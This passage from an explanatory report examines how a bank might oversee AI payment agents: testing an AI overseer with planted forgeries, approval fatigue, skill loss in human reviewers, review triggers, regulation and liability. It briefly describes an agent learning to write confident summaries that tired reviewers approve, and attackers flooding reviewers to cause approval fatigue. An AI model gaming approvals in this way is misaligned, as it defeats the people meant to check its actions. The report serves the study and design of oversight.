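| 10% | 2 points | 860 |
| 10% | 1 point | 3,460 |
| 3% | 1 point | 1,120 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many forgeries. They should all have already fooled the agent, so if the agent accepts one in ten, the bank has to prepare about 900 to get the 90 in the first row. If the bank also runs the overseer on the forgeries the agent rejected, it can fill in a table like the one at the start of this section and calculate the correlation.

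How precisely the bank needs to measure the overseer's miss rate depends on what the overseer may do. If it can only block payments, the bank's earlier figures imply that it pays for itself as long as it catches at least half of the £500 frauds. A test with about 100 forgeries would easily distinguish a miss rate of 17% from one of 50%.

Whether to let the overseer approve large payments in place of reviewers is a much closer decision, because a difference of half a percentage point in the miss rate costs the bank about as much as the reviewers do. To measure a 10% miss rate to within half a point, the bank would need nearly 14,000 forgeries, and it would have to test the reviewers as well. It should therefore keep the reviewers unless a test shows that the overseer's miss rate is several points lower than theirs. A much smaller test can detect a difference of that size.

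The formula works poorly when there are only a few misses. In one of Chen's tests, all the models failed on six of 200 questions, or 3%, and the 95% confidence interval was 1.1% to 6.4%. If the overseer misses none of 300 forgeries, the bank can be 95% confident only that the overseer's miss rate is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million would take about three million forgeries without a miss. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that testing cannot establish the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. They also warned that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at those rates. The bank therefore can't multiply two miss rates of one in a thousand and claim a combined rate of one in a million.

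The bank should send each forgery to the agent as an ordinary invoice and let the agent prepare the payment and its explanation. Khullar and colleagues found that models judged fixed examples from elsewhere more reliably than actions they had just taken, so a test on stored examples can make a model that checks its own work look better than it is. Staff should decide the correct verdicts themselves, because Kim and colleagues found that when a model supplied the answer key, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models by marking the mistakes they shared with it as correct.

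An average can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose the bank plants equal numbers of five kinds of forgery, and the overseer misses 2% of four kinds and 42% of the fifth, false repair bills. Its overall miss rate is 10%, but a fraudster who discovers this weakness will send only false repair bills. The bank should therefore report a separate miss rate for each kind, and plant enough forgeries of each kind to measure it reliably.

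The results apply only to the two model versions tested. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring the correlation again after every update, since two models can start to share more errors even if neither becomes less accurate. At 30 planted forgeries a day, a test of 860 takes about a month, and a supplier may release a new version before it ends. Before using a new version, the bank can test it overnight on the stored forgeries. It can then plant new ones to check whether the result holds for tricks not in the stored set.

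## Giving people oversight work they can do

The invented bank also needs to know its human reviewers' miss rate, which can change within a single shift. In the experiment where Anthropic planted dangerous commands among approval requests, testers refused about 17% of them early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The AI classifier's rate did not change with session length.

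Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to run single commands, compared with 93% in Anthropic's earlier count, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. People may find more to disagree with in a plan, but the gap suggests that they pay more attention to a question that comes up rarely and affects the whole task. Anthropic has an interest in showing that people approve carelessly, because it sells the automatic check that replaces these requests. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Perplexity, another AI company, also told an American government consultation that approval fatigue is a core weakness. Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop checking requests after approving many of them.

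### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in *Ironies of Automation*, which discusses people who supervise automated factories and aircraft. She argued that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to watch the system and take over when it fails, and automation makes both tasks harder.

Even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. An alarm therefore has to detect such events, and Bainbridge asks who will notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

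Taking over from an automated system is hard because skills fade without practice and it takes time to understand what the system is doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it, but someone who has to step in during an emergency doesn't have that time. Emergencies also tend to need unusual actions, so an operator who is out of practice has to be more skilled than normal.

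This weakness may not show early on in a newly automated system, because its first supervisors used to do the work themselves. At the invented bank, someone who paid invoices by hand for ten years may recognise an odd repair bill that a recruit who has only approved agents' payments might miss.

### Does overseeing AI weaken the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply this argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They report no experiment of their own, and the studies they cite vary in how closely they resemble oversight.

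The best direct evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland, whose hospitals had introduced AI that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy. The study compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. The review found no other direct evidence, so this is an early warning that still needs confirmation.

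Other studies offer less direct evidence. Kosmyna and colleagues measured weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is very different from checking a payment. Dhanorkar and colleagues studied a closer case, software developers, who tended to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

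One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for someone to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission during a long task that the person has to keep track of. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, though it doesn't show that people won't adapt.

They also warn of a feedback loop. If a developer treats approvals as evidence of good work and trains the agent on them, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that tired people approve. The bank should therefore not train on its reviewers' approvals until it has checked how good those approvals are. Reid and colleagues add that oversight can weaken this way long before any failure reveals it.

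### What oversight costs

Oversight is also expensive. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) estimates that human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the variable cost of running a bank's AI customer-service agent, and model usage 20% to 25%. This is the consultancy's own figure for one kind of work, and the model's share is larger for tasks such as writing code. McKinsey also expects risk and other specialists to review 10% to 20% of cases when agents sign up new bank customers.

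At those rates, people at the invented bank would review between 28,800 and 57,600 payments a day. Even at 30 seconds each, that is 240 to 480 hours of work, or 30 to 60 full-time reviewers. Managers who want to cut this cost can send reviewers fewer cases or give them less time for each one. Giving them less time appears to save money, but reviewers end up clicking through cases without properly checking them.

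### Choosing a few triggers

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a paper on approval requests, argues that sending more cases to people can make a system less safe. It compares a reviewer who gets five requests and reads each one with a reviewer who has approved 300 harmless requests and then approves a malicious one. A firm should therefore reserve its reviewers' limited attention for the cases where they are most likely to make a difference.

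Microsoft, in the same American consultation, argued for escalating only uncertain or high-impact actions. The Financial Stability Board also wants triggers based on risk. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion article by a technology officer at the database company MongoDB, lists customer impact, value, reversibility and uncertainty as the factors to consider. It adds that each checkpoint should control a risk the bank can name.

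The right limit depends on how many payments exceed it. Bautzer, in *Banks seek to rein in soaring AI agent costs, McKinsey says*, reports a survey in which 72% of retail customers who used AI would let a banking agent carry out one financial task, but would cap what it could approve alone at $500. That is sensible for one person's account. If a fifth of the invented bank's payments exceed £500, a £500 limit would send its reviewers 57,600 payments a day.

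The bank could instead use three triggers. The numbers of cases are illustrative.

| A person decides when | Reason | Cases a day | Time for each | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A payment is above £10,000 | Value | 120 | 6 minutes | 12 |
| A first payment above £5,000 goes to a new or changed account | The bank may not get the money back | 120 | 10 minutes, including a phone call | 20 |
| The overseer holds a payment above £1,000 and the agent cannot resolve the problem | Uncertainty | 160 | 6 minutes | 16 |

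That makes 400 cases and 48 hours of work a day. If each reviewer spends about five hours of an eight-hour shift on cases, the bank needs ten reviewers, who each handle 40 cases a day. Under the earlier arrangement, in which a person reviewed one payment in 100 for 30 seconds, four reviewers would each handle 720.

Suppose that 30 of the 2,880 payments in the earlier arrangement are fraudulent, and that hurried reviewers catch 40% of them, or 12. The three triggers flag 24 of the 30, and reviewers who have time to check catch 75% of those, or 18. At £5,000 each, the six extra catches save £30,000 a day. At £30 an hour, daily wages for full shifts rise from £960 for four reviewers to £2,400 for ten. The bank catches more fraud with the three triggers as long as its reviewers catch more than half of the 24. It should test this with planted forgeries before switching, because people will no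 longer review the other 2,480 payments.

An uncertainty trigger should not rely on the agent to report its own uncertainty. Disagreement between the agent and the overseer is better evidence, though two models that share errors may both accept a forgery as genuine.

An attacker might also try to wear the reviewers out. The Singapore Consensus mentions research at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue. If a fraudster sends 300 strange invoices to hide one forgery, the gateway can group them by supplier so that a reviewer handles them as one case. If there are still too many, the extra payments should wait, because letting them through when the queue is full is what the fraudster wants.

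People can also approve a whole plan instead of each step. For a month-end run of 3,000 regular payments, a reviewer could look at the 40 that differ from last month and approve the whole list. But developers in Dhanorkar's study trusted plans too readily, so the gateway should refuse any payment that isn't on the approved list. The reviewer then doesn't have to trust the agent to keep to the list.

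### Time, information and the authority to refuse

Choosing the right cases for review helps only if the reviewer can judge them. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, drew on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and concluded that people overseeing agents need to know what the system can and cannot do, and be able to observe it, control it, and step in early enough to make a difference. They hold the companies that build and deploy agents jointly responsible for making this possible, instead of leaving it to each user.

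For a payment to a new account, the bank's reviewer needs the invoice, the contract, the supplier's payment history and a phone number that did not come from the invoice. They also need options besides approving or rejecting the payment. Amazon's agent service, for example, can let a person change the details of an action before it runs. With a similar option, the bank's reviewer could correct an amount without rejecting the payment.

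Reviewers also tend to agree with the agent's recommendation if they see it first. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having them record their own decision before they see it. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which techniques of this kind reduced people's reliance on wrong AI advice, although there are signs that users like such systems less. At the bank, recording a decision first would slow down every case, which is another reason to keep the number of cases small.

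Reviewers also need to be free to refuse. If the bank pays them by the number of cases they finish, or they report to a manager with a target for paying invoices on time, they have an incentive to approve. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing such targets and choosing overseers who do not benefit from an approval. The bank should also let any reviewer hold a payment without asking a manager, since a wrong hold typically costs about £5 and a fraud £5,000.

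### Practice without the agents

Bainbridge suggested giving operators direct control for a short period in every shift or, if that was impossible, time on a simulator. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* makes a similar case for people who supervise AI, comparing them with pilots who have to fly regularly without autopilot. It argues that rules should require overseers to show they can override a system correctly.

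The bank's reviewers spend about three hours of each shift away from cases. In one of those hours, each could process five invoices from the start, without seeing the agent's work or the overseer's opinion. They would then compare their results with the agents'. The comparison matters because, as Bainbridge points out, people build this kind of knowledge only by using it and finding out whether they were right.

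Even with practice, people cannot replace the agents in an emergency. If paying an invoice by hand takes five minutes, ten reviewers can make 120 payments an hour, which is 1% of what the agents make. So they should practise choosing the payments that cannot wait, such as wages. Bainbridge also points out that people need time to understand a situation, which is a reason to stop the agents automatically wherever stopping would do little harm, so that nobody has to diagnose a fault at 3 a.m. while it does more damage.

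### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The bank can test its people with the same planted forgeries it uses to test its overseer. Airports already do something similar when they project images of weapons onto X-ray scans of harmless luggage, and Mitchell and colleagues propose it for AI agents. If someone misses several forgeries in a row, the bank can give them a break, a different task or more training.

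If each reviewer gets two planted forgeries a shift, the team reviews 400 in 20 working days. If the team misses 25% of them, its estimated miss rate is accurate to about four percentage points. A single reviewer sees only 40, so the estimate for one person could be out by 13 points. The bank should use the results to judge its triggers and working hours, and be very careful about using them to rank staff. Mitchell and colleagues themselves warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start focusing on their scores rather than the work being measured.

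Bainbridge warned that making an automatic system fail more often, to keep operators alert, teaches them to distrust it. The bank can reduce this risk by planting fake invoices that imitate outside fraud, rather than faking mistakes by the agents, and by telling reviewers the correct answer as soon as they have decided.

### How to read an override rate

An override rate is the share of the system's proposals that people reject. A very low rate may mean that the agents are good or that the reviewers are not paying attention, and it's impossible to tell which from the rate alone.

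A high override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are paying attention either. Among the bank's 400 daily cases, 24 are fraudulent. A careful team might refuse 18 of those and six genuine payments, which is an override rate of 6%. A team that refused 24 cases at random would have the same rate but would catch only one or two frauds on average.

Data protection authorities in Europe have warned that if people agree with an algorithm too often, the decision may count as fully automated. Green (2021) objects in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases, so calling for more overrides can make decisions worse. He argues that if a system needs frequent correction, its owner should improve it or stop using it.

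The bank can make sense of its override rate by comparing it with the planted forgeries.

| Refusals | Planted forgeries caught | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Few | Most | The agents are doing well, and the triggers may be too broad |
| Few | Few | Reviewers are approving without checking |
| Many | Most | The triggers find real problems, and the agents may need repair |
| Many | Few | Reviewers are refusing the wrong payments |

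The bank can also track how reviews change over time. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get quicker while the approval rate stays the same, or reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are ambiguous, because reviewers also get quicker with experience, but the bank can use them to decide when to plant more forgeries.

### What oversight is left when machines do the checking

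Even if all of this works, people at the bank review 400 payments a day out of 288,000. Software checks the rest, and some of that software is AI. There are three main views on whether the people are still in control.

**Setting bounds and judging results is real control.** The bank's managers decide how much they are willing to lose, set the caps and can withdraw the agents altogether. The gateway enforces those caps regardless of how an agent reasons. Company directors control a business in much the same way, without reading its invoices. An article on Mondaq, a website for professional commentary, compares this kind of control with factory safety systems, which turn events too complex for people to follow into warnings they can act on. It describes people in this position as "above" the loop.

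But results may not reveal the harm. If ten dishonest suppliers each bill the bank £4,000 a month for repairs they never made, the bank loses £480,000 a year. Managers who judged by the monthly report would be satisfied, because every payment matched an invoice. They need some results from outside the system, such as in-person inspections of 50 randomly chosen repairs each month. If 2% of repair bills are false, the inspector has a 64% chance of finding at least one in the first month and about a 95% chance within three.

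**Oversight is nominal if the overseer cannot assess single actions.** On this view, a manager who can't tell whether a particular payment was right is relying on the machine to be right. The best evidence for this view is Green's work. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made by algorithms alone, some require that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

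Green found little evidence that people can do what these policies expect. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. Explanations sometimes made people trust wrong answers more, and training did not remove the tendency to defer to automation.

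He also argues that these policies protect the wrong people. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the city's police chief and the companies that supplied the technology blamed the investigators. But the investigators had not chosen the system, and the chief himself had said it was wrong 96% of the time. At the invented bank, a reviewer with 30 seconds per payment could similarly take the blame for a decision that managers made when they set the workload.

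Most of this evidence concerns predictions about people that were made before today's AI agents existed. The bank's reviewers may do better than Green's examples suggest, because they can call a supplier to check a payment, while a judge can't check whether a defendant will commit another crime.

The main weakness of this second view is that it asks for a kind of oversight Green found unreliable, in which people judge individual decisions as an algorithm makes them. He proposes instead that a government agency justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that any human oversight works, and that the public review and approve the case first. That is closer to setting bounds, but it requires much stronger proof. The second view is still partly right, because a supplier whose payment the bank refuses is entitled to a reason. The bank therefore needs people who can reconstruct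 and judge any single decision when someone challenges it.

**Systems that people cannot follow should be slower, or do less important work.** Bainbridge wrote that if an operator must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer must make them by methods and at a speed the operator can follow, even if that is less efficient. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not build one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the system.

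The Mondaq article takes a similar position on AI agents. It ranks them by how complex they are and how serious their consequences can be, and rates payments highest for consequences. It advises firms to start with simple internal work, and to attempt complex, consequential work only with a compelling reason and a very experienced team. It also predicts that better automatic monitoring will eventually let firms take on more of that work.

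Slowing agents down to the pace of human reviewers would greatly reduce the agents' output and may not add much safety. At six minutes a payment, ten reviewers working without a break can follow 100 payments an hour, while the agents make 12,000. The bank would have to give up more than 99% of the agents' work or hire people to do it, and people paying invoices make mistakes and fall for forgeries too. Making an agent wait for approval doesn't ensure that anyone checks its work, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands.

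The bank can apply different views to different tasks. Bounds and regular inspections are enough for filing invoices and for small payments to known suppliers, where the bank can survive the errors it finds late. Large payments to new accounts need someone who can judge the individual case. No agent needs permission to delete the supplier database, so the bank can withhold that permission from all of them.

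### Who checks the overseer?

The first view depends on the automatic checks working, and an AI overseer can also fail. The bank could add a second AI to check the first, but it would then need to know whether the second one works, and it would have the same problem with a third.

Each extra layer also catches fewer forgeries. With the error rates and correlation used earlier, 37 of every 1,000 forgeries get past both the agent and the overseer. A second overseer might catch half of those, and a third overseer might catch only one in three of the rest, because the remaining forgeries are the hardest ones for language models to detect. About 12 would still get through, and the bank would have three overseers to maintain.

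Hurwicz considered this regress in his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). If every guard needs another guard, he said, the chain never ends and nobody can enforce any rule. Yet people do enforce many rules reasonably well, and he gave several explanations for this.

Some rules need no guard because a physical device enforces them. Hurwicz's example is a car park with spikes that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. The gateway's hard limits work the same way. Someone still has to test them and control who can change them, but that is much less work than judging invoices.

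A chain can also end with someone who has both the power and the desire to enforce the rules honestly. Hurwicz calls such people "intervenors" and gives some judges as examples. The bank can look for staff like this, but it has no comparable way to confirm that an AI overseer can be trusted, because a model that behaves well in every test may still fail on a new kind of forgery.

Voters can act as the top guardians by removing officials who tolerate corruption. They need to recognise bad results and have the power to act on them, but they don't need to supervise each police officer. The bank's managers are in a similar position if they can switch off or replace the overseer. Its suppliers are too, to some extent, because an unpaid supplier will complain whatever the overseer reports. But a dishonest supplier who is paid for nothing has no reason to complain.

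Hurwicz also imagined a circle in which guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. This works only if being watched keeps the guards honest. Three AI models arranged this way would all pass a forgery that none of them could recognise.

His last example is a group of officials who took bribes and shared them with their supervisors. Senior officials caught them with a sting operation, partly because it helped their own careers. The bank's planted forgeries are a kind of sting, and they show how the regress can end in practice. The overseer judges hundreds of thousands of payments, but if the bank plants 30 forgeries a day, a person can check in a few minutes how many the overseer caught. Staff made the forgeries, so they know the right answers and don't need another AI to supply them. The forgeries cover only the tricks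 that staff thought of, so the bank still needs its inspections to look for others.

Hurwicz was mainly concerned with guards who could do their job but might choose not to. Rewards and punishments help with that, and they may work on the company that supplies the overseer, for example if its contract ties payment to the miss rate. But they can't make a model recognise a forged repair bill from the invoice alone.

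## Showing who is responsible and that the controls work

The invented bank's managers can plant forgeries to find out how often the overseer fails. People outside the bank also need evidence, and being told that the software did the checking would not satisfy them. A supervisor, such as Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), will want to know who is responsible for the agents and whether the bank can control them. An auditor will want proof that each control ran all year as the bank claims. A court will want to establish what happened to a particular payment and who should bear the loss.

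### The Financial Stability Board's draft and final guidance

In its June 2026 draft, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) allowed for monitoring by AI but kept firms and individuals accountable for it. Its test of real human oversight is whether people have enough "ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". It suggested that firms keep an audit trail of agents' transactions and a responsibility matrix listing who is responsible for a system at each stage of its life.

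The consultation closed on 22 July. The respondents listed by the FSB (2026) include AI companies, private individuals, and associations of banks and insurers. JPMorgan Chase said it was "strongly aligned" with the FSB, and GFMA (2026), a global association for financial firms, thanked the FSB for its leadership. A bank commits itself to little by supporting the guidance, because it is voluntary.

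In a more demanding response, an individual, Stephen T, proposed five additions to turn aspirations into controls that a supervisor can examine. One was that firms should measure how long they take to deactivate a high-risk agent completely, and test this time against a fixed target. A supervisor can check whether the invented bank's last four drills met a 60-second target much more easily than whether its oversight is "appropriate".

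The FSB published the final version on 15 October. The draft had already tied human oversight to the importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use of AI. According to CNA, the changes included the escalation triggers and the call for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses. A firm that sets such triggers has to write down when an agent must stop and ask, and a supervisor can compare that list with what the agent did. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the revisions also cover documentation, transparency and outside suppliers.

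The "synthetic employees" comparison, which the FSB dropped, is imperfect because a bank can't discipline an agent, and evidence about an agent goes out of date faster than an employee's reference. PYMNTS quotes the final report's warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change when they gain new tools or receive new prompts. The comparison still has some appeal, since an employee has a manager, a job description and limited access to the building.

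None of these three news reports lists AI monitoring among the things the FSB removed. A bank that wants to rely on an AI overseer for high-risk payments should still check the final wording rather than quote the June draft, because the FSB strengthened its advice on agents between the two versions.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 is law, but it covers far fewer systems than the FSB's guidance. It applies only to AI that the Act classes as high-risk, which includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud. The Act does not list paying suppliers' invoices as high-risk, so the invented bank's payment agents probably fall outside Article 14. Article 14 would cover a lending agent if the bank used it on applicants in the EU.

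The developer of a high-risk system must design it so that "natural persons", meaning human beings, can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect anomalies
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
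- stop it safely.

Article 26 requires the firm that uses the system to give this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A bank that builds its own lending agent on another company's model is both the developer and the user of that system, so it has both sets of duties.

An AI overseer cannot fill the role because it is not a natural person, but it can help the people who do. For example, it could pick out each day's 50 strangest loan decisions for staff to examine. An automatic stop is also compatible with Article 14 if a person can stop the system too. A lender would therefore not comply if a second AI were the only check on its lending agent, but might comply if its staff used that AI to find doubtful loans and could reverse them.

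It is less clear how many decisions people must examine. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm each match before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for lending, which suggests that people need not approve every loan. But a lender that examined one loan in 10,000 could not be confident that a court would find its oversight effective.

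Courts will not settle this soon, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

### Singapore's framework for agents at runtime

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has worked with firms on a more technical approach. Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a white paper of 3 July 2026, sets out checkpoints that verify and record an agent's proposed action before the agent carries it out. According to The Business Times' *How banks in Singapore put agentic AI to work*, the first checkpoint establishes whether the agent is recognised and registered, and the second looks up in a central store which controls apply to the action.

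The bank's gateway works in much the same way. Keeping every control in one store should also help the bank show which controls were in force on a given day. But a record that a check took place doesn't show that its result was right. If an AI overseer does one of the checks, the bank still needs test results to show how often the overseer is wrong.

Firms developed SAFR under an MAS programme called BuildFin.ai. Berita Harian's *MAS rangka perlindungan ejen AI sektor kewangan* (2026) reports that its case studies involve companies including OCBC, Visa and Mastercard, and that MAS has invited others to help shape the next version. Tan's *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (2026) reports that MAS has since released open-source software that implements the framework.

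Customers will also use their own agents to deal with banks. On 19 November MAS announced that it would help develop a "Know Your Agent" protocol that lets a bank establish an agent's identity, authority and mandate before deciding what the agent may do. The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* reports that the head of MAS, Chia Der Jiun, advised people not to give personal agents their login details. Sharing login details endangers customers' money and makes responsibility hard to trace. A bank that receives only a correct password can't tell whether the customer or the agent sent a payment, or what the customer had allowed the agent to do.

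### Which texts bind

In Britain, the strongest duties come from rules that do not mention AI. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named individuals accountable for parts of a firm's business. The FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance, published in July 2026, left the regime unchanged. But the law firm Freshfields (2026) notes that the review predicts autonomous AI will put increasing pressure on the regime.

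In October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) explains that they show how the FCA applies existing rules and add no new ones. Some firms had deployed AI before deciding who was responsible for it, so staff had no clear way to raise problems.

| Text | Does it bind? |
|---|---|
| The FSB's final guidance | No |
| Singapore's SAFR white paper | No |
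| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk AI, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| The FCA's examples of good practice | No, but they illustrate rules that do |
| Britain's senior managers regime | Yes, now |

Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) predicts that the FSB's voluntary practices will influence supervisors. A bank that ignores them should be ready to explain what it does instead. The FSB also points out that following the practices doesn't excuse a bank from its legal duties.

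### The evidence to keep

The bank already logs what each agent read and did. To satisfy an outsider, it also needs a history of the controls.

| Evidence | What the bank can show with it |
|---|---|
| Each decision, with the version of every control involved | Which rule or model let a payment through |
| Test results, with the pass mark and the date when staff set it | That staff did not choose the pass mark to suit the result |
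| Each change to a limit, with who made it, why, and when it expires | Who accepted the extra risk |
| Each outage, and whether the control failed open or closed | Which payments went out unchecked |
| Who was on duty with the power to stop the agents, and how long their last drill took | That somebody could have stopped the system |
| Near misses, such as a forgery that the overseer passed but a reviewer caught | That the bank acted on warnings |

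The FSB's draft supports the second row, since the FSB prefers thresholds that firms set before they have results. The last row matters because the FCA wants firms' incident reporting to include significant AI failures and near misses, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

The log also has to be complete. An auditor who picks payments from the gateway's log will never find one that bypassed the gateway, so the auditor should start with the bank's account statements and look for each payment in the log. Software can do this for all 288,000 payments a day. A single payment with no log entry shows that an agent or a member of staff can bypass the controls.

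Somebody might also alter the log after an incident. To make changes detectable, the software can give each record a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the record's contents and the previous record's fingerprint. A change to one record then changes every fingerprint after it. If the bank sends the last fingerprint of each day to its auditor, nobody at the bank can rewrite an earlier record unnoticed. The fingerprints don't prove that a record was accurate when the software wrote it.

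If an auditor reruns a stored payment and the overseer approves it only 14 times out of 20, the original approval depended partly on chance. The bank should store exactly what the overseer read, along with the overseer's version and settings, and rerun disputed decisions before the supplier withdraws that version. The FSB's draft also suggests recording an agent's reasoning at each decision. That record is worth keeping, but a model's explanation may not describe what led to its answer, so repeated runs are better evidence.

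In England, a firm generally has six years to sue for breach of contract, so the bank should keep its records at least that long. If the record of each of its million daily actions takes up 20 kilobytes, six years of records take up about 44 terabytes, which is cheap to store. The records contain names and account numbers, so the bank has to restrict who can read them.

### A separate entry for the overseer

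Skadden advises firms to keep a central inventory of their AI. The overseer needs its own entry, rather than being listed as a feature of the payment agents, because its supplier may update it while the agents stay the same. The FCA's examples also cover AI embedded in another system, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The entry should record what the overseer may read, whether it may block or approve payments, its miss rate for each kind of forgery, what happens when it breaks, and when staff will next test it.

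The manager who runs the payment agents should not own the overseer, because that manager has to pay suppliers on time and would benefit from a lenient overseer. A third person, who neither built nor owns the overseer, should validate it. The FSB's draft likewise assigns monitoring after deployment to staff who did not help design the system.

Large British banks already do this for other models. In SS1/23, a 2023 statement, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects them to keep an inventory of models, make a senior manager accountable for model risk and have each model independently validated. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists SS1/23 among the existing texts that regulators consider applicable to AI. The validator should test the overseer together with the agent it checks, to find the errors they share. The validator also needs the power to suspend the overseer's authority, since the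 overseer's owner could otherwise ignore a bad result.

### When the overseer approves a fraudulent payment

Suppose a person at the bank has to approve first payments of more than £5,000 to new or changed accounts, and phones the supplier each time. In September the head of payments has a backlog and lets the overseer approve such payments up to £10,000 instead. There are 80 of these a day and each takes ten minutes, so the change saves about 13 hours of work a day. In November a fraudster posing as a building firm emails the bank new account details and an invoice for £8,200. The overseer approves the payment, and the money is gone by the time the real firm complains.

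Only 2% of firms in a survey cited by Sasha Mills of the Bank of England had deployed agents with broad autonomy, and none used them for core financial actions, according to Head Topics' *MAS Launches AI Missions to Close Regulatory Gap in Financial Tech*.

The law is fairly clear that the bank still owes the building firm £8,200, because paying a fraudster doesn't normally settle a debt to somebody else.

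Investigators would start with the operator, who runs the agents from day to day. They would ask whether the payment went through the gateway, which version of the overseer approved it, what the overseer had read and who could have stopped it. The log shows that the overseer read the invoice and the email, both of which came from the fraudster. Someone on duty could have halted all the agents but had no reason to, and the payment left a second after the approval. The head of payments had the best chance of preventing the loss, at the time of the September change. The record of that change therefore matters more than anything the operator did on the day of the payment.

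Before the senior manager can answer the next questions, the bank has to establish who that is. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the regulators see no need for a dedicated AI role, so in many firms the responsibility falls to the head of operations. The FCA can discipline a senior manager if the firm broke a rule in that manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. One successful fraud doesn't prove that the bank broke a rule, since even good controls miss some fraud. The FCA would have to show that the controls were inadequate.

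It would ask whether the senior manager knew about the September change and what evidence supported it. Suppose the file contains a test in which the overseer missed four of 40 planted forgeries, or 10%. The overseer missed two of the five forgeries that involved changed account details. With so few cases, the true miss rate for this kind of fraud could be anywhere from 5% to 85%. A manager who had asked for the results by type would have had good reason to keep the phone calls.

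Finn, Stringer and Nakvi write in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?* that managers must be able to demonstrate the reasonable steps they took. In a disciplinary case the regulator has to prove its case, but a manager without records will find it hard to reply. In a 2023 precedent that involved a supplier but not AI, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 over the bank's failed move to a new computer system. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised its supplier properly.

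It is unclear how much testing would have been enough. Aveni's *AI agents and the SMCR* (2026) notes that in January a parliamentary committee asked the FCA to publish, by the end of 2026, the level of assurance it expects from senior managers over AI. The October examples create no new expectations, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that in November the FCA reminded firms that obligations for agents remain with the business and its senior managers. The FCA is also planning a framework for agents' delegated authority and accountability. Meanwhile, there is no agreed acceptable miss rate, so managers should record why they accepted theirs when they accept it.

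The supplier of the overseer's model comes last. The model's mistakes do not excuse the bank, because according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA's position is that firms cannot outsource responsibility to technology companies or models. The mistakes affect only whether the bank can recover its loss from the supplier, which depends mainly on the contract. If the supplier promised that the model would miss no more than 10% of forgeries of this kind, and a proper test shows that it misses 40%, the bank has a good claim. The claim is weak if the supplier promised only access to a general-purpose model, since both sides knew that such models make mistakes.

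The answer could change if the supplier had updated the model in October without telling anyone. The bank would then need the old version to show that it would have caught the forgery. Its contract should therefore require notice of updates, access to earlier versions for several months and help with investigations. According to Ropes & Gray, some firms have held back from using other companies' AI to make decisions because it is unclear who is legally responsible for them.

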